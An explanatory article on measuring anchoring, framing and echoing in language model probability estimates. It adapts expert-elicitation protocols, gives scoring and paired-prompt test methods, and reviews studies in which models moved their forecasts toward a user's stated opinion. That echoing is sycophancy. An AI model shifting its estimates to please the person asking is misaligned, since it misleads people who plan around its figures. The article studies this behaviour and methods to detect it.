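# Reducing anchoring and echoing in language model probability estimates with structured expert-judgement methods

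## Structured expert judgement, anchoring and echoing

Structured expert judgement is a family of fixed, recorded procedures for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts and combining them. Risk analysts, health economists and ecologists use it when data are missing and a decision cannot wait. Many of its steps guard against influences that shift people's estimates without adding information, such as an earlier number, the wording of the question or the opinion of whoever spoke first. Similar influences can shift the probability estimates of large language models, and adapted versions of the same steps may reduce these shifts.

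In a fictional example, a company has promised that a new data centre will open by 31 December. In September, a user pastes two news reports about its construction into a chat with a model, asks how likely the centre is to be running by that date, and adds, "I'd say 80%." The model answers 60%. The user then opens a new chat and sends the same question and reports without that remark, and the model answers 40%. The second version is a neutral prompt, which contains the question and its evidence but no suggested number, leading wording or opinion.

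Anyone who has to plan around the opening date now has two probabilities from the same model and the same evidence. Part of the 20-point difference may be chance, since a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. The number 80 may also have pulled the estimate upward, as may the model's tendency to agree with the person asking. If the questioner knows the site well, some of the increase may be justified.

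### How to read a probability from a model

The simplest method is to ask for a number and take what the model writes, as the questioner did. This works with any chat system, but the figures are coarse. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly on multiples of five. This makes shifts hard to measure, because a model that already answers 100% cannot go higher, however strongly a new sentence influences it. Jhang also tried asking for five candidate probabilities with weights instead of a single figure. The share of answers at the extremes fell in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points, but in the worst case the averaged estimate also moved 13.7 points less in response to new evidence.

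A second method is to run the same prompt many times in separate chats and average the results. Models choose their words partly at random, so one run might return 55% and the next 65%. Averaging removes most of this random variation, but not errors that every run shares. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version for questions with many possible answers, which runs each question four times (32 times for a set of competition mathematics problems), finds the most common answer, and averages the confidence stated in the runs that gave it. For a yes-or-no forecast, the analyst can average all the runs.

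The remaining method bypasses the written answer. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. An analyst with access to those probabilities can use them directly. The same paper on confidence priors fixes the start of the answer as "0." and looks at the probabilities P(d) of the ten digits that might follow, rescaled so that they sum to one. The estimate is

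c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), summed over d = 0 to 9,

where the added 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range. Suppose that in the data-centre example the digit 5 has probability 0.3, the digit 6 has 0.5 and the digit 7 has 0.2. Then c = 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.64. The written answer would most often begin "0.6" and hide the spread. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) applies the idea to both digits of a percentage, with results comparable to those from averaging repeated samples. A footnote there concedes that the calculation should strictly allow for the dependence of the second digit on the first.

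For a yes-or-no question, a shorter method is to divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This does not work for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that the probability of such a model's first token does not measure its final answer.

Token probabilities may be a better guide to a model's confidence than the figure it states, but they also depend on the prompt. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of factual questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732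 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, this change altered whether stated or token confidence better matched the share of correct answers. These results concern answers to factual questions, which are quite different from forecasts about a building site. Even so, anyone reporting a token probability should report the prompt as well. Using token probabilities doesn't remove the influence of the questioner's remark either, because "I'd say 80%" is part of the text from which the model computes its digits.

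### Anchoring, framing and echoing

Anchoring occurs when an estimate moves toward a number seen beforehand, whether or not the number is informative. If the prompt includes the data centre's distance from the capital, 80 kilometres, and the estimate rises from 40% to 45%, the distance has acted as an anchor.

Framing is a change in the estimate when a question is reworded without changing its content. When asked whether the centre will be running by 31 December, the model answers 40%. When asked whether the centre will miss that date, it answers 50%, which implies a 50% chance of success. Human experts do the same. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter on expert advice in conservation, cites a study in which estimates of an action's effectiveness differed between questions about mortality and questions about survival, although the two should add up to 100%.

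Echoing occurs when a model's estimate moves further toward the questioner's stated view than that view justifies as evidence. It is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, applied to estimates. For example, the questioner writes "I'm fairly sure they'll make it", without giving a number, and the model's estimate rises from 40% to 55%.

The remark "I'd say 80%" contains both a number and an opinion, so it can cause anchoring and echoing at once, and a single comparison with the neutral prompt cannot separate them. Some opinions also carry information that should change the model's estimate. For example, a questioner who installed the centre's power supply last week knows something that the news reports may not contain. Echoing is only the change beyond what such information warrants, so measuring it requires some judgement of how informative the opinion was.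 Anchoring on an irrelevant number is easier to diagnose because the estimate should not change at all.

### Where the idea of anchoring comes from

The standard demonstration of anchoring is by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

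Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number at hand, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. The starting number can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence written upward from 1, and 2,250 among those who saw it written downward from 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

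Psychologists later proposed a different mechanism, selective recall. To decide whether the true figure is above or below 65%, a person briefly considers whether it could be 65% and recalls facts consistent with that figure. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person makes an estimate. On this account, the estimate is based on real evidence, but the anchor has skewed which evidence the person considers.

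The two accounts suggest different remedies. If people adjust too little, it helps to keep irrelevant numbers away from them or to give them both a low and a high starting point. If the anchor skews recall, it helps to ask for evidence that points the other way. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites an experiment in which people's confidence matched their accuracy better after they had listed reasons against their own answer. Neither account was written with language models in mind. Something loosely like selective recall could conceivably occur in models that reason in writing, where an early "80%" might lead to a paragraph of reasons for optimism, and that paragraph to a higher number. The human experiments cannot establish whether this happens.

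Tversky and Kahneman also traced over-optimism about deadlines to anchoring. A project finishes on time only if several things all go right, but people start from the high probability of a single step and adjust too little for the number of steps. Suppose the data centre needs a grid connection, a cooling system, a fire certificate and a delivery of servers, each with an independent 90% chance of being on time. The chance that all four are on time is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

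The order of questions can anchor people's answers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports an exercise from ten of his training courses. He asked participants for the probability that the number of Muslims in England and Wales at the 2011 census exceeded 8 million, and the probability that it exceeded 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. About 90 people answered each version, and they were not a random sample of any population, so he calls formal analysis indicative at best. However, the pattern appeared separately in every course, apart from one inversion in one of them.

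### Four protocols

The best-known protocols all start with the same step. They differ mainly in how much experts may talk to one another and in whether a formula or the group produces the final answer.

The Delphi method was developed in the mid-1940s to improve technology forecasts. Experts work separately and, in the traditional form, never learn each other's identities. Each sends an estimate to a facilitator, usually with written reasons. The facilitator returns a summary of the group's estimates, and the experts revise theirs. There are usually two or three rounds, and the result is the mean or median of the final estimates. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, point out that the method has no established definition of consensus. The European Food Safety Authority's variant does not seek consensus; experts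 give full probability distributions, which are averaged after a fixed number of rounds. Delphi limits anchoring in the first round because each expert gives an estimate before seeing any figure from the group. From the second round on, the experts have seen the group summary, so a drift toward the middle could be learning or anchoring.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts together with a trained facilitator. They agree on an exact definition of the quantity and review a dossier of evidence. Each expert then privately writes down a lower and an upper limit, outside which the true value would be very surprising. The facilitator tests these limits by asking the expert to imagine a report that the value lies just beyond them. If the report would be believable, the limits are too narrow. After this test, the expert gives a median, which the true value is equally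 likely to fall above or below, and then quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The group sees everyone's figures, discusses the differences, and agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing it all. O'Hagan explains that asking for the limits first is meant to reduce anchoring. The expert has only their own numbers to anchor on, and the two limits pull the median in opposite directions, so their effects should roughly cancel. To avoid introducing other anchors, SHELF leaves until the group stage any question in which the facilitator names a value and asks for its probability. An expert on the data centre would therefore give the earliest and latest plausible opening dates, then a median date. A curve fitted to the answers would give the probability for 31 December.

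IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, with their reasons. They see each other's figures without names, discuss them with a facilitator, and give a second private estimate. They don't have to agree, and the analyst averages the second-round figures. The private first round guards against echoing, and asking for the limits first guards against anchoring, since experts who start with a best estimate tend to set their limits too close to it. The case for asking for limits is weaker when experts are estimating the probability of a one-off event. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, still recommend it because it makes people consider how they might be wrong, but they call the benefit to the best estimate a "sensible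 but insufficiently tested intuition". They also observe that IDEA experts hold strongly to their own first figures and move only when they hear good reasons, so a private first estimate seems to work partly by giving experts an anchor of their own.

Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, keeps experts' estimates separate throughout. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of seed questions whose answers only the analyst knows, and a formula gives more weight to experts who did well on the seeds. Experts may discuss the task in general, but they don't see one another's estimates, so they can neither anchor on them nor correct them. O'Hagan separately objects to the extreme percentiles that the model asks for. In another of his exercises, people allowed about 90 minutes for a taxi journey whether he first asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost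 sure" of, which suggests that they did not distinguish the two.

No one knows which protocol gives the best estimates. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to compare them properly. O'Hagan explains that such an experiment is difficult because it would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, and many questions in their field whose answers later become known.

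### Scoring estimates and measuring shifts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives 60%, 30% and 90% for three data centres and only the last opens on time. The squared differences are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and their mean is about 0.15. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single outcome is weak evidence about which estimate was better. If the centre in the example misses its date, the neutral 40% scores 0.16 and the 60% scores 0.36, but if it opens on time, the scores are reversed.

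Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 60% to each of 50 events and 24 happen, the observed frequency is 48%, so the model is 12 points too high at that level. A similar test applies to ranges. The true value should fall inside a 98% range 98% of the time, but in most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it fell outside in about 30% of cases. Good calibration is not enough by itself. If 40% of all data centres open on time, a model that answers 40% for every data centre is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish those likely to open on time from those likely to be late.

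Log odds make shifts at different probability levels comparable. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). For 40% this is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405, and for 60% it is +0.405, so the questioner's remark shifted the log odds by 0.81. Percentage points can mislead near the ends of the scale. A move from 50% to 55% is a shift of 0.20, while a move from 90% to 95% is a shift of 0.75, because it halves the chance that the event will not happen. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log odds, which is a practical nuisance because stated answers crowd at the extremes.

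### Which human problems carry over to models

Many of the steps in these protocols exist to manage people. Junior experts defer to senior ones even when the juniors are more accurate, and members of a group keep doubts to themselves to protect their reputations. Soares and colleagues add motivational bias, which arises when an expert has a stake in the outcome. A model has no career or working relationships to protect, but that does not make its estimates independent. The move from 40% to 60% illustrates that it still defers, for some reason other than reputation. Jhang cites work by Bajaj and Tiganj in which models deferred more readily to an earlier answer when its label attributed it to a human expert, so it may still be wise to hide who gave which estimate.

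The clearest advantage of a model over a human expert is that an analyst can reset it. A person who has heard "80%" cannot forget it on request, so O'Hagan had to compare different people who saw his questions in different orders. A fresh chat with any memory feature switched off doesn't include the earlier remark, so the same model can answer with and without it. A model can also answer thousands of questions, whereas Hanea and colleagues pass on advice that about 20 a day is reasonable for human experts. This makes it much more practical to compare protocols. However, seed questions are harder to find for a model, because its training data may contain the answers.

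The main disadvantage is shared error, since averaging helps to the extent that errors differ and cancel. It helps a little even within one person. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites an experiment in which people made a second estimate after considering why their first might be wrong. Averaging the two improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 7 for averaging the estimates of two people. Repeated runs of one model are much more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of two runs of the same model correlated at 0.906 and those of two different models at 0.591. N estimates whose errors correlate at r are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, so thirty runs of one model are worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and one run from each of thirty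 different models about 1.65.

Choosing models from different developers may help, though the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. The study of small models found no clear difference between families. Both findings may be right, because the 2025 paper measured agreement on wrong answers in multiple-choice tests, while the study of small models measured the size and direction of numerical errors.

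*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models come from three different companies, and at least GPT-4o is now old. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. By the same formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

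## Measuring how far a prompt shifts an estimate

The 60% and 40% in the data-centre example are single answers, so part of the gap between them may be chance. If answers to either prompt vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of about 14 points. A gap of 20 points or more would then appear in about one comparison in six, even if the questioner's remark had no effect.

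Setting a model's temperature to zero does not fully remove random variation between runs. Most providers offer this setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites studies in which outputs still varied between identical requests at zero temperature, and on hosted services that users expected to be deterministic. In the sycophancy tests in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 148 conversations were run twice with identical settings, and the two verdicts on the model agreed only 79.1% of the time. The paper recommends treating any single verdict as having an error margin of about 20% and relying on averages. This advice also applies to requests for a single number, although they leave less room for chance than free-form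 conversations do.

### The paired-prompt test

The test compares versions of the same question that differ in one respect.

1. Write a neutral prompt for each question.
2. Copy it and add one element, such as a number or an opinion. Make a high and a low version of that element.
3. Run every version many times, each time in a fresh chat, with the same model and settings.
4. Average the runs of each version and take the differences between versions within each question.
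5. Average those differences over all the questions, and bootstrap over questions to find the margin of error.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) builds such pairs from templates. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager must decide what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The control version asks only for the share. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A language model fills in the scenario's details once, and the program copies them into both versions, so the extra question is the only difference. The remark "I'd say 80%" contains both a number and an opinion, so testing it takes more than one pair. An analyst can test the number alone with an irrelevant distance of 80 kilometres, and the opinion alone with a remark that contains no figure.

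Adding any sentence to a prompt may move the estimate, whatever number the sentence contains, for instance by drawing attention to the deadline. The high and low versions differ only in the number, so they share this effect, and it cancels when the analyst subtracts one estimate from the other. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) filled one template with the anchors 10 and 65, then with other pairs from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90, always 55 points apart. Each estimate was the average of all answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by their token probabilities, which avoids the randomness of sampled answers. Valencia-Clavijo also left the original question about African countries in the United Nations out of the overall results, because the models may have seen that experiment in their training data.

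In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from a separate group that saw no anchor. This makes anchors about equally extreme across questions. Neutral runs of a model could replace that group, but their estimates may be so alike that the two percentiles almost coincide. A fixed gap is then more practical.

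Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, queried each model 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends sampling repeated answers or using token probabilities, and advises against changing the temperature to make results less variable. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a lower temperature can change the average answer as well as the spread. The test could then describe a model that behaves differently from the one people use. Averaging over more runs reduces the variability without changing the expected answer.

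Comparing within questions matters because neutral estimates may range from 5% to 95% across a set of forecasts for reasons unrelated to the remark. Wang illustrates the gain with 164 programming problems on which two models have similar scores. The difference between the scores must be 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level with one answer per problem and no pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaged answers. The same statistics apply to comparing two prompts.

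The bootstrap estimates how much the result depends on the particular questions in the test. A program draws 40 questions at random from a set of 40, allowing repeats, and computes their average shift. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If the analyst has worded each question in several ways, the program should draw each question with all its wordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows this rule because paraphrases of one question are not independent, so treating them as separate questions would make the interval too narrow.

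More runs and more questions reduce different kinds of error. Let R be the standard deviation of single answers, B the standard deviation of the true shift from one question to another, K the number of runs per version and N the number of questions. The standard error of the average shift between two versions is then

√[(B² + 2R²/K) / N].

With R = 10 points, B = 12 points and 40 questions, the standard error is 2.9 points with one run per version and 2.1 with five. Increasing to 50 runs only reduces it to 1.9, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. With 160 questions and five runs per version, it falls to 1.1. A user who cares only about the data centre therefore needs many runs of that one question, while anyone making a general claim about a model needs more questions.

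Two checks can show whether the test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The equivalent here is to run the neutral prompt twice and compare the results as though they came from two different versions. The paper builds on an earlier method by Kaplan, which also used positive controls, conditions with a known effect. For the data centre estimate, a report that the building has burned down could serve as a positive control. If the estimate does not fall, there is probably a fault in the prompt or in the code that reads the answers.

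The analyst should also settle the design before looking at any results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested anchoring in nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 defensible combinations. The measured effect ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to stronger than the effects usually found in people. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration, and each result concerned a single question, so averages over many questions would vary less. Even so, someone who tried several designs and reported only one could easily find strong anchoring or none. Vaccaro proposes registering the exact model version, the full prompts, the number of runs and the rules for unusable answers in advance, along with any earlier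 prompts tried.

### The anchoring index and the log-odds shift

In the data-centre example, the analyst runs four versions of the prompt 100 times each. One is neutral, one adds that someone called Daniel says 80%, and two give the questioner's own view, as 80% in one and 10% in the other. The single answer of 60% turns out to have been somewhat high.

| Version | Average estimate | Log odds | Shift from neutral |
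|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | −0.41 | |
| Daniel says 80% | 48% | −0.08 | +0.33 |
| The questioner says 80% | 55% | +0.20 | +0.61 |
| The questioner says 10% | 30% | −0.85 | −0.44 |

The anchoring index is the difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors:

index = (estimate with high anchor − estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the questioner's two remarks, the index is (0.55 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.25/0.70 = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6, and Vaccaro puts it at 0.3 to 0.6. Comparing each estimate with the neutral one gives a separate index for each remark. The high remark moved the estimate 15 of the 40 points toward 80%, an index of 0.38, and the low remark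 moved it 10 of the 30 points toward 10%, an index of 0.33.

Results should keep the sign of the index. Huang and colleagues use medians and take the absolute value, because some models moved away from the anchor on a few questions. Taking the absolute value counts those moves as anchoring. It also makes random variation look like an effect, since small positive and negative values no longer cancel when averaged over questions. Their count of clearly anchored questions is safer because it requires both a statistically significant difference and an index above 0.4, but it can still include moves away from the anchor.

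An index from the 80-kilometre test would measure anchoring alone, but the 0.36 in the example does not, because the questioner presented the numbers as their own opinions.

An analyst can split the log-odds shift into steps, which helps to separate the influences in such a remark. The questioner's 80% raised the log odds by 0.61 in total, multiplying the odds of an on-time opening by about 1.8. Of this, 0.33 already appeared when the same figure came from Daniel, and the remaining 0.28 appeared only when it came from the questioner. The 0.28 is the better candidate for echoing, since the number and the wording are otherwise the same. This is not conclusive, because a questioner who visits the site knows more than a stranger called Daniel and deserves more weight. The first 0.33 may also be unjustified, since it is an error if Daniel's view is worthless as evidence.

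Answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log odds, so the analyst needs a rule for handling them before the analysis starts. One option is to replace them with 1% and 99%. The choice of replacement can change the result a great deal. A move from 95% to 100% is a shift of 1.7 in log odds if 100% is replaced with 99%, and 4.0 if it is replaced with 99.9%. Averaging the runs before converting to log odds makes the problem less frequent. It also helps to report the shift in percentage points, so readers can see whether a large figure comes from a few extreme answers.

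### BASIL

The split between a third party's view and the questioner's view comes from *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for distinguishing sycophancy from reasonable changes of mind. In its abstract condition, the prompt supplies a piece of evidence and asks for the probability of an outcome. In the third-party condition, the prompt says that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will happen because of that evidence. In the user condition, it says "I believe" instead of naming someone. None of the opinions contains a number, so numerical anchoring cannot explain the shifts.

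The third-party and user conditions differ only in who holds the opinion, so comparing them isolates the effect of that change. The abstract and third-party conditions differ in how they present the evidence as well as in whether someone holds an opinion. The abstract prompt for the main method begins "Suppose we know that the following happens", while the third-party and user prompts mention the evidence only as the reason for someone's belief. A model might reasonably treat the evidence as less certain in those two prompts, which would hide part of the opinion's effect.

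Atwell and colleagues also measure whether an opinion makes the model's estimates less consistent with one another. Call the outcome X and the evidence E. The model estimates the probability of X without the evidence, P(X), and the probability of the evidence if X happens and if it does not, P(E|X) and P(E|not X). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the estimate that the model should reach after learning E:

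P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))].

In the data-centre example, X is an on-time opening and E is news that the grid connection is finished. Before the news, the model's estimate of X is 40%. Its probability that the connection would be finished by now is 60% if the centre will open on time and 30% if it will not. The consistent estimate, P*, is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If the model answers 50% when given the news, its error is 7 points. Over many questions, the error is the square root of the average squared difference between P* and the model's answer (the root mean square error). The effect of an opinion is the error with the opinion minus the error without it.

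The benchmark P* accounts for the news about the grid but gives no weight to someone's belief that the centre will open on time, so any justified response to that belief can count as error. P* also depends on three other estimates from the same model, all of which may be poor. Across the experiments, 6.3% of the benchmarks were undefined, and 16.7% were exactly 0 or 1, values that leave no uncertainty.

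The tests cover three kinds of judgement. In the first, the model reads part of a real conversation, such as a negotiation or an argument between Wikipedia editors, and predicts how it will end. In the second, it judges whether an action is moral. In the third, it judges whether an action is socially acceptable, and the evidence is the country where the action takes place. A GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the first two tasks, and two annotators checked a sample. They rated 92% of the sampled evidence as good for the moral judgements but only 77% for the conversations, the task closest to forecasting.

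The next table gives the average log-odds shifts when each model answered once at temperature zero. The two parts do not always add up to the total.

| Model | Total shift | Abstract to third party | Third party to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
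| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |

All six models moved toward the user's view, and for each one the difference between a third party holding the opinion and the user holding it was statistically significant. From a neutral 40%, a shift of 0.15 would lead to about 44%, and a shift of 1.16 to about 68%. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift appeared when a third party held the opinion, so its total alone would be misleading. The two Llama models barely responded to a third party's opinion but moved a long way toward the user's.

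The exact figures depend heavily on how the model gives its estimate. When Atwell and colleagues took five samples per question, the total for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.51, while the total for GPT-4o mini rose from 0.40 to 0.56, the highest of the six. They also tried asking the model once how often it would predict the outcome if asked ten times. This produced an average error of 0.43 in the abstract condition, against 0.31 for a direct question, so it is a poor substitute for repeating the question.

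Most of these models are small or old, so the study's design is more useful today than its ranking of the models. Four have between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the smallest total shift in the table, is much less capable than the best models released since.

Echoing can reduce the measured error, in these models and in others. Suppose a model that should have reached 57% answers only 50%, and the questioner's optimism raises this to 57%. The error disappears, although the model had no better reason for its answer. If the model had already gone too far, to 65%, the same 7-point shift would take it to 72% and nearly double its error. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in all six models. The user's opinion reduced the error by 0.09 to 0.36 where a model had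 updated too little, and increased it by 0.03 to 0.21 where it had updated too much, although two of those increases were not statistically significant. This is partly arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must make it worse. The two effects can cancel when the questions are combined. Across all questions, the change in error was between −0.03 and +0.06, which could give the false impression that the opinions hardly mattered.

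A model can also be consistent without being accurate, because it can update a poor initial estimate exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still end with a poor answer. The models' initial estimates in these tests had an average Brier score of 0.296, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With five samples per question, the score was still 0.267. Atwell and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the models for consistency, which reduced its total shift in most of their comparisons, but this does not show whether the resulting probabilities are accurate.

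### Three results to report together

Anyone who claims to have reduced anchoring or echoing should report how far the prompt still shifts the estimate, how the model responds to good evidence, and how accurate it is on questions whose answers are now known, because any one of these results can look good while another gets worse.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) show in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* why measuring the shift is not enough. They counted how often models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt supported a different one. In half the cases, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 78% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 21%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Sonnet 5 adopted it in 98% of cases and Opus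 5 in 27%. Opus 5 was less responsive to trustworthy sources as well as to users, so its lower rate of adopting users' suggestions does not by itself make it the better model.

The gap between the models could exist simply because Opus 5 was more certain of its first answers, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself before and after measures to reduce sycophancy. Instructions that mentioned only the user also made the models less willing to follow reliable sources. Among the frontier models, the drop in sycophancy and the drop in willingness to follow reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87. These figures are based on changed answers rather than changed probabilities, but a forecasting prompt that tells a model to ignore the user's opinion could easily have the same side effect.

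To measure warranted updating, the analyst adds evidence of known strength and compares the model's shift with the one the evidence should produce. Suppose that, in past projects, a certain inspection result was twice as common before on-time openings as before late ones. That result should double the odds of an on-time opening, a log-odds shift of 0.69, which raises a 40% estimate to 57%. A model that moves to 48% has shifted by 0.33, about half the warranted amount. Evidence of known strength is rare in real forecasting, so some test questions may have to be artificial, with the strength stated in the prompt. Judging the update by the eventual outcome would be a mistake because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, good evidence can support a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can happen to be true.

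Suppose a remedy makes the model answer 40% to every question about a data centre, whatever else the prompt contains. Adding "I'd say 80%" or "I'd say 10%" no longer changes the answer, so the anchoring index and the log-odds shift are both zero, and the remedy is perfect on the first measure. But the answer also stays the same when the prompt includes the inspection result or a report that the building has burned down. If 40% of the centres open on time, the Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

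Accuracy needs its own test because a model can pass the other two and still be wrong. If its neutral estimate is 70% for centres that open on time only 40% of the time, the estimate is too high even if the model ignores the questioner's opinion and responds correctly to new evidence. A constant 70% would have a Brier score of 0.33. The analyst should use events decided after the model's training data ends, compute the Brier score for each version of the prompt, and compare the versions within questions as before. The added opinions should be wrong as often as they would be in practice, or the analyst should report the scores for right and wrong opinions separately. Otherwise, if the opinions are nearly always right, the model will score better by agreeing with them.

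## How far numbers and wording move estimates

In most tests of anchoring, language models estimate quantities, such as a price or a count, and in most tests of wording, they choose an answer. Few tests of either kind have them estimate the probability of an event, and only those apply directly to a forecast like the 40% for the data centre. The others can show which conditions make a model easy to influence, but not how many percentage points a forecast would move.

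### Numbers in the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo asked six open models to estimate quantities, such as the percentage of countries in the United Nations that are Asian. The average answer usually rose when a high number replaced a low one in the prompt, but the size of the rise varied widely between models. All six models date from before 2025 and are small (the largest is Llama 2 7B), so the result is mainly of historical interest. Valencia-Clavijo also cites older studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including one by Lou and Sun that found limited success with prompts meant to prevent anchoring.

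*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) uses a stricter control. The study turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers, ranging from a low anchor to a high one. For a question whose true answer was 27 days, the anchors were 15 and 49. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that showed one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced the number with a row of X's and was otherwise identical. The study's main aim was to find the pathways inside the models that carry anchoring, but it also reports how far the answers moved. It tested four models from 2024, in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

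*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested models on a pricing scenario. GPT-4o, another 2024 model, showed significant anchoring, and GPT-4.5 showed less. The other models gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor. This could reflect sound judgement or a fixed rule that would also ignore useful information.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions about general knowledge and questions about invented quantities, which the model could not have learned in training.

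In the last of these experiments, the number in the prompt was a claim about the answer itself. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. Yang told the models in one prompt that the passage had exactly two more errors than it really had, and in another that it had two fewer.

The table gives the anchoring index for each experiment. For Owusu and colleagues and for Yang, the index here is the reported shift divided by the distance between the two anchors. All the results concern quantities.

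| Study | Models | Question | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owusu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, base and instruction-tuned | Estimates after a slot-machine number | 0.25 and 0.34 |
| Owusu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | The same | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Prices | 0.13 and 0.06 |
| *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* | gpt-oss-120B | General knowledge | 0 |
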